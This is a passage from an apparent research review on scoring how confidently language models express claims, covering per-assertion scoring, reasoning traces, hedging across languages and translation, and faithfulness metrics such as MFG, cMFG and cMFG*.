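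Direct ratings suggest that a plain statement may sound less confident than one that explicitly expresses certainty. In the examples that Tao and colleagues publish, five people rated the plain statement "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina" between 70 and 85, with an average of 78. A sentence that began "I'm positive" got between 85 and 95, with an average of 90. Two sentences can't establish a general rule, but a scorer that automatically gave the plain one 100 would be 22 points above the average human rating.

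Training may also treat plain statements differently from boosted ones, which is a reason to score them separately. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model, a program that developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86, so plain and boosted statements were further apart than boosted and hedged ones. If training rewards plain wording, a model may use it by default, whatever its level of confidence.

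This doesn't make the plain statement sound less confident, and a faithfulness measure still needs a number for it. A scorer could return the label "plain" and a number, such as 0.8, based on human ratings of plain statements. Other researchers could then change the number, for example to 1.0, and check whether a study's conclusion still holds.

### Long answers

Take this invented reply to a traveller who asks about Lima:

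"Lima is the capital of Peru and lies on the Pacific coast. The Spanish founded it in 1535. I think the airport is in Callao. The last bus to the airport leaves at 11:40 pm."

A scorer can process it in four steps:

1. Split the text into assertions. There are five here, because the first sentence contains two.
2. Attach each hedge to its own claim. "I think" applies to the location of the airport and has no effect on the bus.
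3. Decide what to do with any general disclaimer.
4. Score each assertion, compare it with the model's internal confidence, and average the gaps.

Yona and colleagues define the last step for a reply with n assertions as:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |expressed confidence − internal confidence|

With invented scores, the reply about Lima looks like this:

| Assertion | Expressed | Internal | Gap |
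|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is the capital | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| It is on the Pacific coast | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| The Spanish founded it in 1535 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| The airport is in Callao | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| The last bus leaves at 11:40 pm | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| **Average** | **0.90** | **0.78** | **0.18** |

The reply's faithfulness of 0.82 looks fairly good, but the model was almost guessing the bus time, and the traveller could miss a flight because of it. Adding five easy facts with gaps of 0.05 would raise the score to about 0.89 without making the bus time any more reliable. Averaging expressed and internal confidence separately before comparing them is even worse, because a claim that is too firm can cancel out one that is too hesitant; here it gives a gap of only 0.12. Also reporting the largest gap, or the share of claims with a gap above 0.3, would reveal the problem.

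The result also depends on how finely the scorer splits the text. If it treats the first sentence as a single assertion with a gap of 0.05, faithfulness falls from 0.82 to 0.79. Two studies that use different splitting prompts can therefore get different scores for the same reply.

Some replies combine an assertion with a refusal. When Ji and colleagues asked which famous piece the opera *The Tsar Sultan* contains, the model named the composer, Rimsky-Korsakov, but said it couldn't verify whether the opera contained a famous piece. A scorer that extracts only the claim about the composer will rate the reply as fully confident, although the user didn't get an answer. Scorers should record the refusal alongside the claim's score.

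Disclaimers are harder to assign to particular claims. "I'm an AI and can make mistakes" could apply to every claim in a reply, but if a chatbot adds it to every reply, it doesn't help a reader decide which claims to check. Lowering all five scores for the Lima reply by 0.2 would make the scores for the well-known facts too low and still leave the score for the bus time much too high. A disclaimer with a clear scope, such as "I'm not sure about the transport details", should lower the scores of the claims it covers. It would be safer to record a general disclaimer separately and test whether it changes how readers rate individual claims.

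Models also add stock phrases that limit a claim without expressing much doubt. Yona and colleagues list ten random examples of hedged answers that a model gave when prompted to express uncertainty, and two of them start with "As of my last update". One of these gives 1986 as the last year Mexico reached the World Cup quarter-finals. The phrase allows for a more recent quarter-final, but it doesn't suggest that the model is unsure about 1986. A scorer that treats it as an ordinary hedge will underestimate the answer's expressed confidence.

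### Reasoning traces

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* splits a reasoning model's trace (the text it writes before its answer) into steps at the blank lines and averages the steps' scores. The researchers score whole steps instead of assertions because they are interested in the reasoning process rather than the facts in it. But this gives a one-line "Hmm, let me check" the same weight as a long calculation, and the scorer has to handle steps that make no claim.

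Here is an invented trace with plausible scores:

| Step | Expressed confidence |
|---|---|
| The total is 24. | 1.0 |
| Wait, did I count the 6 twice? | 0.0 |
| Yes, so the total is 18. | 1.0 |
| Adding the numbers again gives 18. | 1.0 |

The average is 0.75, although the model ends with a firm answer that it has checked. The low score for the question is realistic, because one example in the June 2026 study's prompt gives 0.011 to a text made up of two questions. The same prompt gives refusals the maximum score, even though they don't state an answer either.

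Changes of mind can cause the reverse error. The first step keeps its score of 1.0 even though the model later withdraws the claim. If a trace firmly gave the answer as 24, then 18, then 24, then 18 again, every step would score 1.0, but a person who read the whole trace would probably doubt the final answer. Scoring each step separately misses this doubt because it comes from the contradiction between steps.

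These problems make one of the main findings of the June 2026 study harder to interpret. The researchers compared two small models with versions trained further on long reasoning traces. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Internal confidence here is estimated from token probabilities and the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing text).

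| Model | Expressed, original | Expressed, reasoning version | Internal, original | Internal, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.463 | 0.841 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.959 | 0.584 | 0.911 | 0.925 |

The reasoning versions wrote traces eight to ten times as long, with more hesitation, self-questioning and corrections. The researchers conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution match their internal confidence. Some of the drop probably comes from scoring routine checks as doubt, though the traces may well sound more cautious too. The internal measure also partly reflects how predictable the text is. A model can be almost certain that its next words will be "Wait, is that right?" and so have high internal confidence in a step that the judge scores near zero.

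The scores do seem to contain some useful information. One of the models, QwQ-32B, expressed an average confidence of 0.753 on competition mathematics, where it answered 87% of the problems correctly, and 0.545 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it answered 11% correctly. But an average over a trace is a poor substitute for the confidence of its final answer. Researchers could score the answer separately, count the questions in the trace without scoring them, and mark claims that the model later withdraws. They could then repeat the comparison without those questions to see how much of the drop remains.

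### Doubt without a hedge

When an answer offers alternatives, such as "in either the first or second episode", Yona and colleagues have their judge extract one assertion for each episode and score both 0.5. Ji and colleagues give the whole answer a single score of 0.5. Scoring each episode separately is more precise, because the claim that it was one of the two is quite firm. It also works for uneven alternatives, such as "probably the second, but maybe the first", which could get 0.7 and 0.3. If a model's repeated answers are split equally between the two episodes, its internal confidence in each is also 0.5, so the "either" reply is perfectly faithful.

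A model can also give a vaguer answer. Suppose a model is asked for a man's birth year 20 times and answers 1961 nine times, 1962 six times and 1964 five times. Its internal confidence in 1961 is 0.45, but all 20 answers are compatible with "in the early 1960s", so its internal confidence in that is 1.0. A plain "He was born in the early 1960s" therefore deserves a high score for expressed confidence. The model's uncertainty about the exact year shows up as missing detail, which a confidence score doesn't measure.

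Yona and colleagues asked models to give a less specific answer when they were unsure of the details. Faithfulness scores hardly changed: they were between 0.51 and 0.54, compared with 0.52 to 0.57 for the ordinary prompt. A model that always answers decisively scores 0.5. The instruction may have had little effect on how specific the answers were, so this isn't strong evidence that vaguer answers can't help.

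The prompt that Tao and colleagues use to grade correctness marks vague answers as not attempted, such as "around 100k" and "more than 50k" when the correct answer is 120k. A study that drops every answer marked as not attempted could therefore remove some of a model's most careful answers along with its refusals. The prompt also marks a list of alternative names for Obama's daughters as incorrect, even though one of the alternatives is right.

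## Does one confidence scale work across languages and cultures?

Almost all the scorers and reference ratings described so far are for English. A researcher can also score Japanese answers from 0 to 1, but a Japanese 0.7 and an English 0.7 are comparable only if readers of both languages use the scale the same way. The few studies that compare readers find differences, but it is often hard to tell whether the readers, the translation or the choice of phrases caused them.

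### Where languages put the doubt

English usually expresses doubt with separate words, often near the start of a sentence. Japanese tends to put the marker at the end, as in this sentence that Hara and Davis use:

*Emi-ga igirisu-ni itta nichigainai*
Emi-SUBJECT England-to went must
"Emi must have gone to England."

Without its last word, the sentence is a flat statement that Emi went. A scope rule that runs from the marker to the end of the clause, like BioScope's usual rule for verbs, would miss the uncertain claim because it comes before the marker. Japanese also has no spaces between words, so even a simple word list needs a program to find the word boundaries.

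Some Japanese markers, called evidentials, show how the speaker came to know something. Adding *rashii* to *ame ga futte iru* ("it is raining") gives "it is apparently raining". Matsubara (2017) explains in *The Semantics and Pragmatics of the Japanese Evidentials -Rashii, -Sooda, and -Yooda* that such markers can make speakers seem less committed to what they say. But a speaker who heard about the rain from a trusted friend may use one and still be sure. Speakers also use them to be polite.

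German has modal verbs and small particles that are hard to translate word for word:

*Das dürfte Lima sein*
that would-be-allowed Lima be
"That's probably Lima."

*Das ist wohl Lima*
that is PARTICLE Lima
"I suppose that's Lima."

The German word *wohl* can mean "probably" or "well", so a scorer that relies on a word list would wrongly mark *Ich fühle mich wohl* ("I feel well") as doubtful. In *Semantics and Pragmatics of Vague Probability Expressions*, Kipper and Jameson (1994) measured which probabilities German speakers associate with 12 adverb phrases and 17 modal verb forms. Most of the 29 expressions fell into three fairly uniform classes, so a scorer for German text may not need a separate value for each expression.

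In some languages, the confidence marker is part of the verb. In Ojibwe, an Indigenous language of North America, *aakozi* means "he is sick", and *aakozidog* can mean anything from "he must be sick" to "he might be sick". A scorer built for English would give those two translations very different scores, so the result would depend on which one the translator chose.

### How often writers hedge

Writers in different languages hedge at different rates. In *These forecasts may be substantially different from actual results*, Kranich and Bicsár (2012) marked every expression in company letters to shareholders that presented a claim as less than certain.

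| Letters | Words | Hedges | Hedges per 10,000 words | Hedges that were verbs such as "expect" or "believe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 38,325 | 105 | 27 | 58 |
| German, translated from English | 37,290 | 70 | 19 | 20 |
| German originals | 41,729 | 60 | 14 | 12 |

The English letters had nearly twice as many hedges per word as the German originals, and more than half of the English hedges were verbs of belief. Someone searching German text with a translated English word list would therefore look for the wrong expressions. Kranich and Bicsár counted only hedges, so their results don't show whether German writers use more boosters.

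They expected politeness to explain the gap. If it did, a larger share of the hedges in the English letters than in the German originals would be in statements about the past and present, where a company usually knows the facts. The share was 32% in English and 25% in German, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Hedges in Bidirectional Translations of Publicity-Oriented Documents* (2023) found that hedges tend to be more common in English political texts than in Chinese ones. A scorer that compared chatbots by raw hedging rates could count such differences in habit as differences in confidence.

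### Translated probability words

International accounting standards use phrases such as "virtually certain", and accountants in different countries need to interpret them alike. In *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, Doupnik and Richter (2003) asked American accountants and German-speaking auditors to express such phrases as percentages. Some of the auditors read German translations and others read the English originals, which helps separate the effect of translation from differences between the readers.

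| Readers | Phrase | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | virtually certain | 91.8% |
| German speakers reading English | virtually certain | 86.2% |
| German speakers reading German | so gut wie sicher | 91.9% |

The translation works well here because two differences cancelled out. The German speakers gave the English phrase a lower value than the Americans did, but they gave the German phrase a higher value than the English one. But in 8 of 21 comparisons, American readings of the English differed significantly from German readings of the translation.

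Thirty-one auditors rated phrases in both German and English, so differences between people can't explain differences between the languages. In eight pairs, including *wahrscheinlich* and "probable", they gave the German phrase a significantly more extreme value.

Doupnik and Richter attribute more of the differences to language and culture than to translation. However, their test of culture compares Americans with German speakers reading English as a second language, who may choose less extreme numbers because they are less sure of the words. Auditors with good English gave similar answers to those with weaker English, which counts against this explanation. But only 62 German speakers read the English phrases, so this comparison could easily miss a difference of five points.

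A translation can also be wrong. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "unlikely" as a probability below 33%. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, found that the Chinese version of the IPCC's 2007 report translated "unlikely" with a word that literally means "impossible". When they showed the word to 84 Chinese students, 51% said it meant a probability of zero.

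Harris and colleagues used a better translation and still found differences. The median Chinese reading of "likely" was 50%, although the IPCC uses the word to mean more than 66%. One reason may be that *kěnéng*, a common translation of "likely", also means "possible". The Chinese students' readings of the probability phrases averaged about 20 points from the middle of the scale, compared with 32 points for 110 British students.

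In a second study with people in public parks, the Chinese median for "likely" was again 50%. But Chinese readers interpreted "very unlikely" as the IPCC intended more often than British readers did. Stretching all Chinese scores away from the middle would therefore improve the scores for some phrases and worsen them for others.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readings became more accurate, and more similar across languages, when the text gave the numerical range next to each phrase. The wording alone therefore seems to cause part of the disagreement between languages.

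*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 matched human estimates for some English probability words but diverged from them in Chinese contexts. An LLM judge that does well in English would therefore need a separate test in Chinese.

### Seven languages, 560 phrases

Terranova and colleagues studied chatbot wording rather than the small set of formal phrases that accountants and climate reports use. They collected ratings in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. To produce the wording, they had GPT-5 mini answer multiple-choice questions at several levels of confidence, with phrases such as "I can say with certainty that it's b." They chose 80 answers per language, 20 at each of four levels, for a total of 560.

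Ten native speakers of each language gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer, judging only by the wording. Each answer had 7 to 10 ratings after some raters were excluded. The last column shows how often the raters' ranges split into two groups that didn't overlap.

| Language | Raters kept | Average lowest | Average highest | Answers with split ratings |
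|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 39% | 61% | 14% |
| French | 10 | 37% | 63% | 5% |
| German | 10 | 37% | 61% | 4% |
| Italian | 10 | 47% | 69% | 14% |
| Hindi | 7 | 39% | 68% | 13% |
| Japanese | 9 | 34% | 60% | 25% |
| Chinese | 8 | 41% | 66% | 1% |

Italian and Hindi raters rated the least confident answers higher than the other raters did, and Japanese raters rated the most confident ones lower. Differences were smallest for moderately confident answers. In the other languages, many of the splits between raters came from a single outlier, but in Japanese, 8 of the 20 split answers had at least two raters in the smaller group. Japanese raters disagreed, for example, about a double hedge that means "I can't assert it, but it may be a".

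For the second-lowest level, the paper's table ranks English and German above Hindi and Italian, and those two above Japanese and Chinese. This is probably a misprint. If the ranking were right, English and German should also be clearly above Japanese and Chinese, making twelve significant differences, but the table gives only eight. Eight would be correct if Hindi and Italian ranked above the other four languages.

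### Readers or phrases?

Terranova and colleagues say these results confirm cultural and linguistic differences, but the raters in each language judged different phrases. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, and a second automated step then made them sound more natural, with special instructions for most languages. GPT-5 mini may have written firmer "lowest confidence" answers in Italian than in English. The researchers checked samples by hand in English and Italian but relied on translation back into English for the other languages, so unnatural wording may also have affected the ratings.

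The groups of raters are small too. If people's average ratings differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between two groups of ten has a margin of error of about 9 points, slightly more than the 8 points between the midpoints of the Italian and English ranges. The published significance tests appear to treat the 20 answers at each level as the sample, so they don't account for which ten people took part.

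The average confidence for English phrases is unclear because the paper's figures give two different values. The midpoint of the raters' ranges gives 50%, but the calibration error for the human ratings gives 44.5%. That error counts every answer as correct, so it equals one minus the average confidence. Both methods give the same average for each of the other six languages, but English could rank in the middle of the seven at 50% or at the bottom at 44.5%.

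The rule for excluding raters may have hidden some cultural differences. Terranova and colleagues removed anyone whose lowest value for a highly confident answer was below 40%, or whose highest value for a low-confidence answer was above 60%. This removed three raters for Hindi, two for Chinese and one for Japanese, but none for the four European languages. Some may have been careless, but others may have understood the phrases differently, which is what the study was meant to measure.

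### Fitting the curves and scoring new phrases

To fit a Beta distribution to each phrase, Terranova and colleagues calculate how much of the curve falls inside each rater's range, from lᵢ to uᵢ, and choose the α and β that maximize:

Σ log(F(uᵢ) − F(lᵢ))

F(x) is the share of the curve below x. Suppose three raters give the ranges 50–80%, 60–90% and 55–75%. All three include 60–75%, so a very narrow curve in that region gets an almost perfect score. Multiplying the shares of the curve inside each range gives about 0.5 for Beta(20, 10) and 0.99 for the much narrower Beta(200, 100), although both have a mean of 0.67. The means are more trustworthy than the spreads, because when the ranges overlap the method favors a curve much narrower than the uncertainty the raters reported.

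The researchers also tested three ways to score new phrases. The best, a similarity search, converts a phrase into a vector, finds the rated phrases with the most similar vectors, and takes a weighted average of their scores that favors closer matches. If the three closest phrases have scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80 and similarities of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, the weights are about 64%, 24% and 12%, and the new phrase scores 0.69.

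| Method | Average error in the mean |
|---|---|
| Similarity search | 0.075 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.152 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.183 |

The similarity search did about equally well in all seven languages, with errors from 0.063 in Hindi to 0.086 in Italian. The larger models may have had too few examples to learn from. But GPT-5 mini wrote both the training and the test phrases, so close matches were probably easy to find. Every answer was a short sentence about an option letter, and the results may not apply to paragraphs by other chatbots or to phrases that people write. Terranova and colleagues warn that the multilingual vectors may treat phrases as similar because their English equivalents are.

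The researchers then used the search to score the answers of 23 models. Across all methods of measuring confidence, the models were better calibrated in English than in any other language except French, where the difference wasn't significant. For hedged wording, language still made a difference after they adjusted for accuracy. Some of that difference could come from the raters, because each language's scores depend on a different group of 7 to 10 people.

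### Five languages and three categories

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) used broader categories and many more answers. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, each with three prompts. The prompts contained ten example answers, half confident and half uncertain, with phrases that crowdworkers had supplied in each language.

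Three people per language rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. The researchers grouped the ratings into weak (1–2), moderate (3–5) and strong (6–7). The table shows the raters' agreement (kappa), how often GPT-4o included a marker as instructed, and the published share for each category.

| Language | Kappa | Answers with a marker | Categories among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
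| English | 0.45 | 29% | 42% strong, 4% weak |
| French | 0.44 | 89% | 9% weak |
| German | 0.38 | 55% | 53% strong |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 77% | 59% weak |
| Mandarin | 0.26 | 23% | 80% strong |

Agreement among ordinary readers may be lower still. Rathi and colleagues rated 15 answers in each language, asked 15 people to rate the same answers, and kept the six whose ratings were closest to their own. They chose three of those six based on how long each person had taken. This process could have excluded someone whose interpretation was common but different from the researchers'.

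The low kappa for Mandarin is partly due to its lack of weak phrases. If two raters agree on 80% of phrases and use the three categories equally often, kappa is 0.70. If both call 80% of phrases strong, 15% moderate and 5% weak, they would agree by chance more often, so the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40.

Rathi and colleagues conclude that the models follow each language's norms, with more hedges in Japanese and more boosters in German and Mandarin. But these shares describe only the answers with a marker, less than a quarter of GPT-4o's Mandarin answers. The models may also have copied the example phrases. And the mix depends on how the raters classified a few very common phrases, shown here with "Lima" as the answer:

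| Phrase | Word for word | Category |
|---|---|---|
| *Rima da to omou* (Japanese) | Lima is that think | weak |
| *Rima da to omowareru* (Japanese) | Lima is that is-thought | moderate |
| *Je pense que c'est Lima* (French) | I think that it-is Lima | moderate |
| *Ich denke, dass es Lima ist* (German) | I think that it Lima is | moderate |
| *Es ist wahrscheinlich Lima* (German) | it is probable Lima | weak |
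| *It is likely Lima* (English) | | moderate |

The phrases for "I think" have roughly the same dictionary meaning in each language, but only the Japanese one counts as weak. If the Japanese raters had called it moderate, the share of weak markers in Japanese could have been much lower. The German result for *wahrscheinlich* is also surprising, since Doupnik and Richter's auditors thought it stronger than "probable". The two results could easily differ because of method, since one came from three raters using a seven-point scale and the other from a few dozen auditors giving percentages.

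To label the Llama models' answers, Rathi and colleagues trained a classifier on each rater's labels and took a majority vote of the three classifiers for each language. The individual classifiers were right about 78% of the time on average, compared with 84% for a human rater. Researchers can use them to score text in four languages besides English, but only into three broad categories.

### Sounding sure and being relied on

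Rathi and colleagues also tested how people use the answers. They recruited 45 people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each participant played a version of Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, with 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, and decided from the wording alone whether to rely on each reply.

Because the same people answered in both languages, differences between nationalities can't explain the results. Participants were about as likely to rely on hedged answers in French or German as in English, but more likely to rely on them in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues conclude that Japanese speakers discount hedges, perhaps because hedges are so common in Japanese.

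However, readers also relied more on answers with moderate phrases and boosters in Japanese. If they had only been ignoring markers more in Japanese, they should have relied less on answers with boosters. The results fit better with readers being more willing to accept any Japanese answer that contains a marker.

Participants relied on 79% of boosted answers in Japanese and 66% in English, but the English figure averages all three groups, which can make the comparison misleading. Participants relied on only 55% of boosted answers in French, well below the English average, but the French speakers treated boosters about the same in both their languages. They probably relied on the AI less in general.

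Reliance and perceived confidence can rank languages in opposite orders. Terranova and colleagues' raters gave Japanese boosters lower confidence scores than English ones, while Rathi and colleagues' participants relied on Japanese boosters more. The studies used different people and phrases, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a scorer would probably rate Japanese boosters above English ones if trained on reliance, and below them if trained on perceived confidence.

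Reliance also depends on how hard it is to check an answer, how serious a mistake would be and how much the reader trusts chatbots. Someone can think an answer sounds doubtful and still accept it because the question doesn't matter. To measure expressed confidence, researchers should ask readers how sure the text sounds and record reliance separately.

### Using an English scorer on translated text

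Translating Japanese answers into English and scoring them with an existing English scorer can give the wrong confidence score, even when the translation is good. "I think it's Lima" accurately translates *Rima da to omou*, but an English scorer estimates how confident the sentence sounds to English readers, which may differ from how confident the original sounds to Japanese readers. Translating *to omowareru* as "it is thought" makes the answer sound like a report of other people's opinion, although the Japanese can express the writer's own cautious conclusion.

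*Evidential English adverbials and their French equivalents in a specialised parallel corpus* reports that French translations sometimes omit English adverbs that indicate the source or certainty of a claim. When the omitted adverb is a hedge, the translation sounds more confident than the original and gets a higher score.

*CONFI-Lingual*, by Chechelnitsky, Ganesh Lakshmy and colleagues, tested how often a language model changes the confidence of text it translates. The researchers had GPT-4o translate English phrases into 17 languages and back, 3,570 round trips in total, and scored the confidence of the English before and after. In one case, "I'm pretty certain it's" came back from Kannada, a language of southern India, as "it may be surprising that".

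They report that 74.6% of the phrases kept about the same confidence, 15.2% gained confidence and 10.2% lost it. But they counted a change as significant only if it exceeded one standard deviation of all the changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 68% of them fall within that limit however large the changes are overall, so the 74.6% is weak evidence of how reliable the translations are.

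The limit was also only 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the scorer's average error of 0.314. Some of that error probably cancels out when the scorer compares two similar phrases, but the rest could still account for many of the changes. The direction of the changes is in doubt too. The published formula subtracts the final score from the original one, so a positive result should mean that confidence fell, but the researchers interpret it as a rise. A round trip can't show which translation caused a change, and the second translation may undo a mistake made in the first.

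A better test would use answers originally written in Japanese. Japanese readers could rate the originals, while English readers and the scorer rate the translations. Comparing the two groups of readers would show what changed in translation or interpretation, and the scorer's own error would be the gap between its ratings and those of the English readers.

### Dialects, second languages and smaller languages

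Far less labelled text is available for training scorers in other languages than in English. Kranich and Bicsár's German letters contain 130 marked hedges, while BioScope has more than 20,000 English sentences. The letters are useful for studying how German companies write, but 130 examples from one kind of text are too few to train a general detector. Terranova and colleagues' phrases cover more languages, but their ratings apply to whole answers and don't mark which words express doubt or what those words apply to.

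Most studies of varieties of one language compare countries. Kucharski's quiz found almost no average difference between Americans and Britons. Doupnik and Richter found few differences between German, Swiss and Austrian auditors, though only eight of the auditors were Austrian. Budescu describes a test that used American answers to set new probability ranges for the IPCC's phrases. The new ranges matched about 40% of Australian and British interpretations, while the official ranges matched 26%.

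These results suggest that a scorer built for one such country can be used in another without losing much accuracy. But they provide little evidence about regional or social dialects, and professional auditors may share a standard vocabulary that other speakers don't use.

Another gap is how confident text sounds to people who use a chatbot in their second language. If German speakers generally read "virtually certain" as 86% and Americans read it as 92%, a scorer based on American readers would rate the phrase about six points too high for German speakers. Terranova and colleagues had native speakers rate each language, so their English scores don't show how the many people who learned English later would interpret the same answers.

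In languages with little digital text, an LLM judge may also struggle to understand the answer. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports a judge's accuracy in 23 languages, averaged over the two possible verdicts. It was 93.6% in English, 92.9% in Albanian, 83.1% in Swahili and 74.9% in Yoruba. These figures don't measure confidence scoring, and neither do Datta and Baitalik's tests in Hindi and Bengali, which tested judgments of correctness. But a judge that often misunderstands Yoruba is unlikely to score Yoruba hedges well.

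Researchers could start by asking 20 or 30 Yoruba speakers to rate the confidence of about 50 common phrases, including plain statements and refusals. This wouldn't be enough data to train a large model, but it would show whether an existing judge puts the phrases in the right order and how far its scores are from the speakers' ratings.

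## How do scoring errors distort findings about model honesty?

Studies of whether chatbots are honest about their uncertainty usually report faithfulness, which is 1 minus the average gap between expressed and internal confidence. Errors in measuring either kind of confidence often make a model look less faithful than it is, but they can also make an overconfident model look more faithful or rank two models in the wrong order.

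### From one answer to a score for a model

The simplest score for a whole test, mean faithful generation (MFG), is the average faithfulness of all the answers. Yona and colleagues point out that MFG depends heavily on how confident the model is. If a model always sounds certain, the faithfulness of each answer equals the model's internal confidence in it. On easy questions, where that confidence is high, such a model could have an MFG of 0.95 without ever hedging.

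They therefore also use conditional MFG (cMFG), which gives every level of internal confidence equal weight. They sort the answers by internal confidence into ten equal-width bins from 0 to 1, average the faithfulness in each bin, and average the ten results. For a model that always sounds certain, the bin averages are about 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, so its cMFG is 0.5.

A model that always expresses some other level of confidence, d, gets:

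cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

The table shows the scores for several ways of answering that ignore internal confidence completely.

| What the model expresses | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always 1 (certain) | 0.50 |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.50 |
| A random level between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Always 0.69 ("probably") | 0.71 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.75 |

Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline both for always answering decisively and for answering at a random level of decisiveness. The random baseline is 0.5 only if every answer is either fully decisive or fully hedged. With levels in between, a model could score 0.7 using hedges unrelated to how sure it is.

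Another problem is that some bins may be empty. If a model's internal confidence never falls below 0.6, six of the ten bins contain no answers. Filling them with 0.5 would give a perfectly faithful model a cMFG of only 0.70. To avoid this, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use a revised version called cMFG*. They sort the answers by internal confidence, divide them into bins with equal numbers of answers, and weight each bin by the width of the confidence range it covers:

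cMFG* = Σ (width of bin × average faithfulness in bin) / Σ (width of bin)

The perfectly faithful model now scores 1, but the baselines rise too. If internal confidence ranges from 0.6 to 1, a model that always sounds certain has a cMFG* of 0.80, and one that always expresses 0.8 confidence has a cMFG* of 0.90. A cMFG* of 0.75 could therefore be good for one model and poor for another.

The two metrics can also differ on which model is more faithful. These averages over ten datasets come from Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, who gave the first three models a prompt describing them as highly aware of their own uncertainty.

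| Model | cMFG* | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B with a similar prompt | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Gemini-3-Flash does better than Gemini-3.1-Pro on cMFG but worse on cMFG*. The prompt slightly worsens Qwen3-8B's result on one metric and clearly improves it on the other.

### What the published scores mean

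In 2024, Yona and colleagues found that none of their five models scored above 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. When they prompted the models to hedge uncertain answers, the best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on the PopQA questions. GPT-4 reached 0.63 on the same questions when the prompt included examples. Adding "probably" to every answer would have scored about as well as Gemini Ultra. The weak correlation between expressed and internal confidence, found even for the best combinations of model and prompt, is better evidence than these scores. The models hedged some answers despite high internal confidence and stated others firmly despite low internal confidence.

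Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets in *MetaFaith*. Average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions about uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results makes the second range somewhat too high. More elaborate prompts, such as those that included examples with worked reasoning, added up to 0.08. The paper's own method, which uses a language model to write prompts about self-reflection, improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

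Some individual scores are suspiciously low. If each answer contains one claim and all ten bins contain answers, cMFG can't fall below 0.25, even for a model that sounds completely unsure when it is confident and completely certain when it is not. Yet OLMo2-7B scored 0.08 on mathematics problems and Tulu3-70B scored 0.13 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Empty bins are a likely cause. If an empty bin counts as 0, a perfectly faithful model that always gives the same firm answer scores only about 0.1, because all its answers fall in the top bin.

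Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, where the task was to say whether a text contains a hallucination. Their answers were mostly firm, so a score of 0 would mean that almost every answer conflicted with the model's own repeated answers. A measurement fault seems more likely. Without HaluEval, Gemini's average with the best prompts rises from 0.61 to 0.67, moving it from just behind two open models to first place.

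### Three scorer errors

The effects of scorer error are easiest to see by comparing two imaginary models, one that is perfectly faithful and one that always sounds certain. Both have internal confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Scorer | Perfectly faithful model | Model that always sounds certain |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pulls scores 40% of the way towards 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
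| Random error with a standard deviation of 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

A scorer that avoids extremes might give 0.8 to an answer that readers would rate 1, and 0.2 to one they would rate 0. For the faithful model, the scorer's error is 0.4 times the distance between the readers' rating and 0.5. That distance averages 0.25, so the average gap is 0.10 and faithfulness falls from 1 to 0.90. For the model that always sounds certain, every score drops from 1 to 0.8, which is closer to its internal confidence on most answers, so its faithfulness rises from 0.50 to 0.66. The difference between the two models shrinks from 0.50 to 0.24.

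Random error produces an average gap of 0.15 × √(2/π), or about 0.12, so the faithful model scores 0.88. Testing more answers doesn't fix this, because faithfulness depends on the average size of the gaps, regardless of direction. Random errors cancel out in an average of the scores themselves, but here errors of +0.1 and −0.1 both lower the faithful model's score. The overconfident model loses only about 0.01, because most of its gaps are already large and an error is about as likely to shrink them as to widen them. These figures ignore the limits of the scale. If the scorer clips scores to the range 0 to 1, the faithful model gets about 0.89 and the overconfident model about 0.55.

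Scoring errors that depend on topic or language can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose half of the questions are in English and half in Japanese, and the scorer is accurate in English but rates the confidence of Japanese answers 0.20 too high. Model A expresses slightly too much confidence in both languages. Model B expresses the right amount of confidence in English but hedges too much in Japanese.

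| | Expressed minus internal, English | Expressed minus internal, Japanese | True faithfulness | Measured faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0 | −0.25 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

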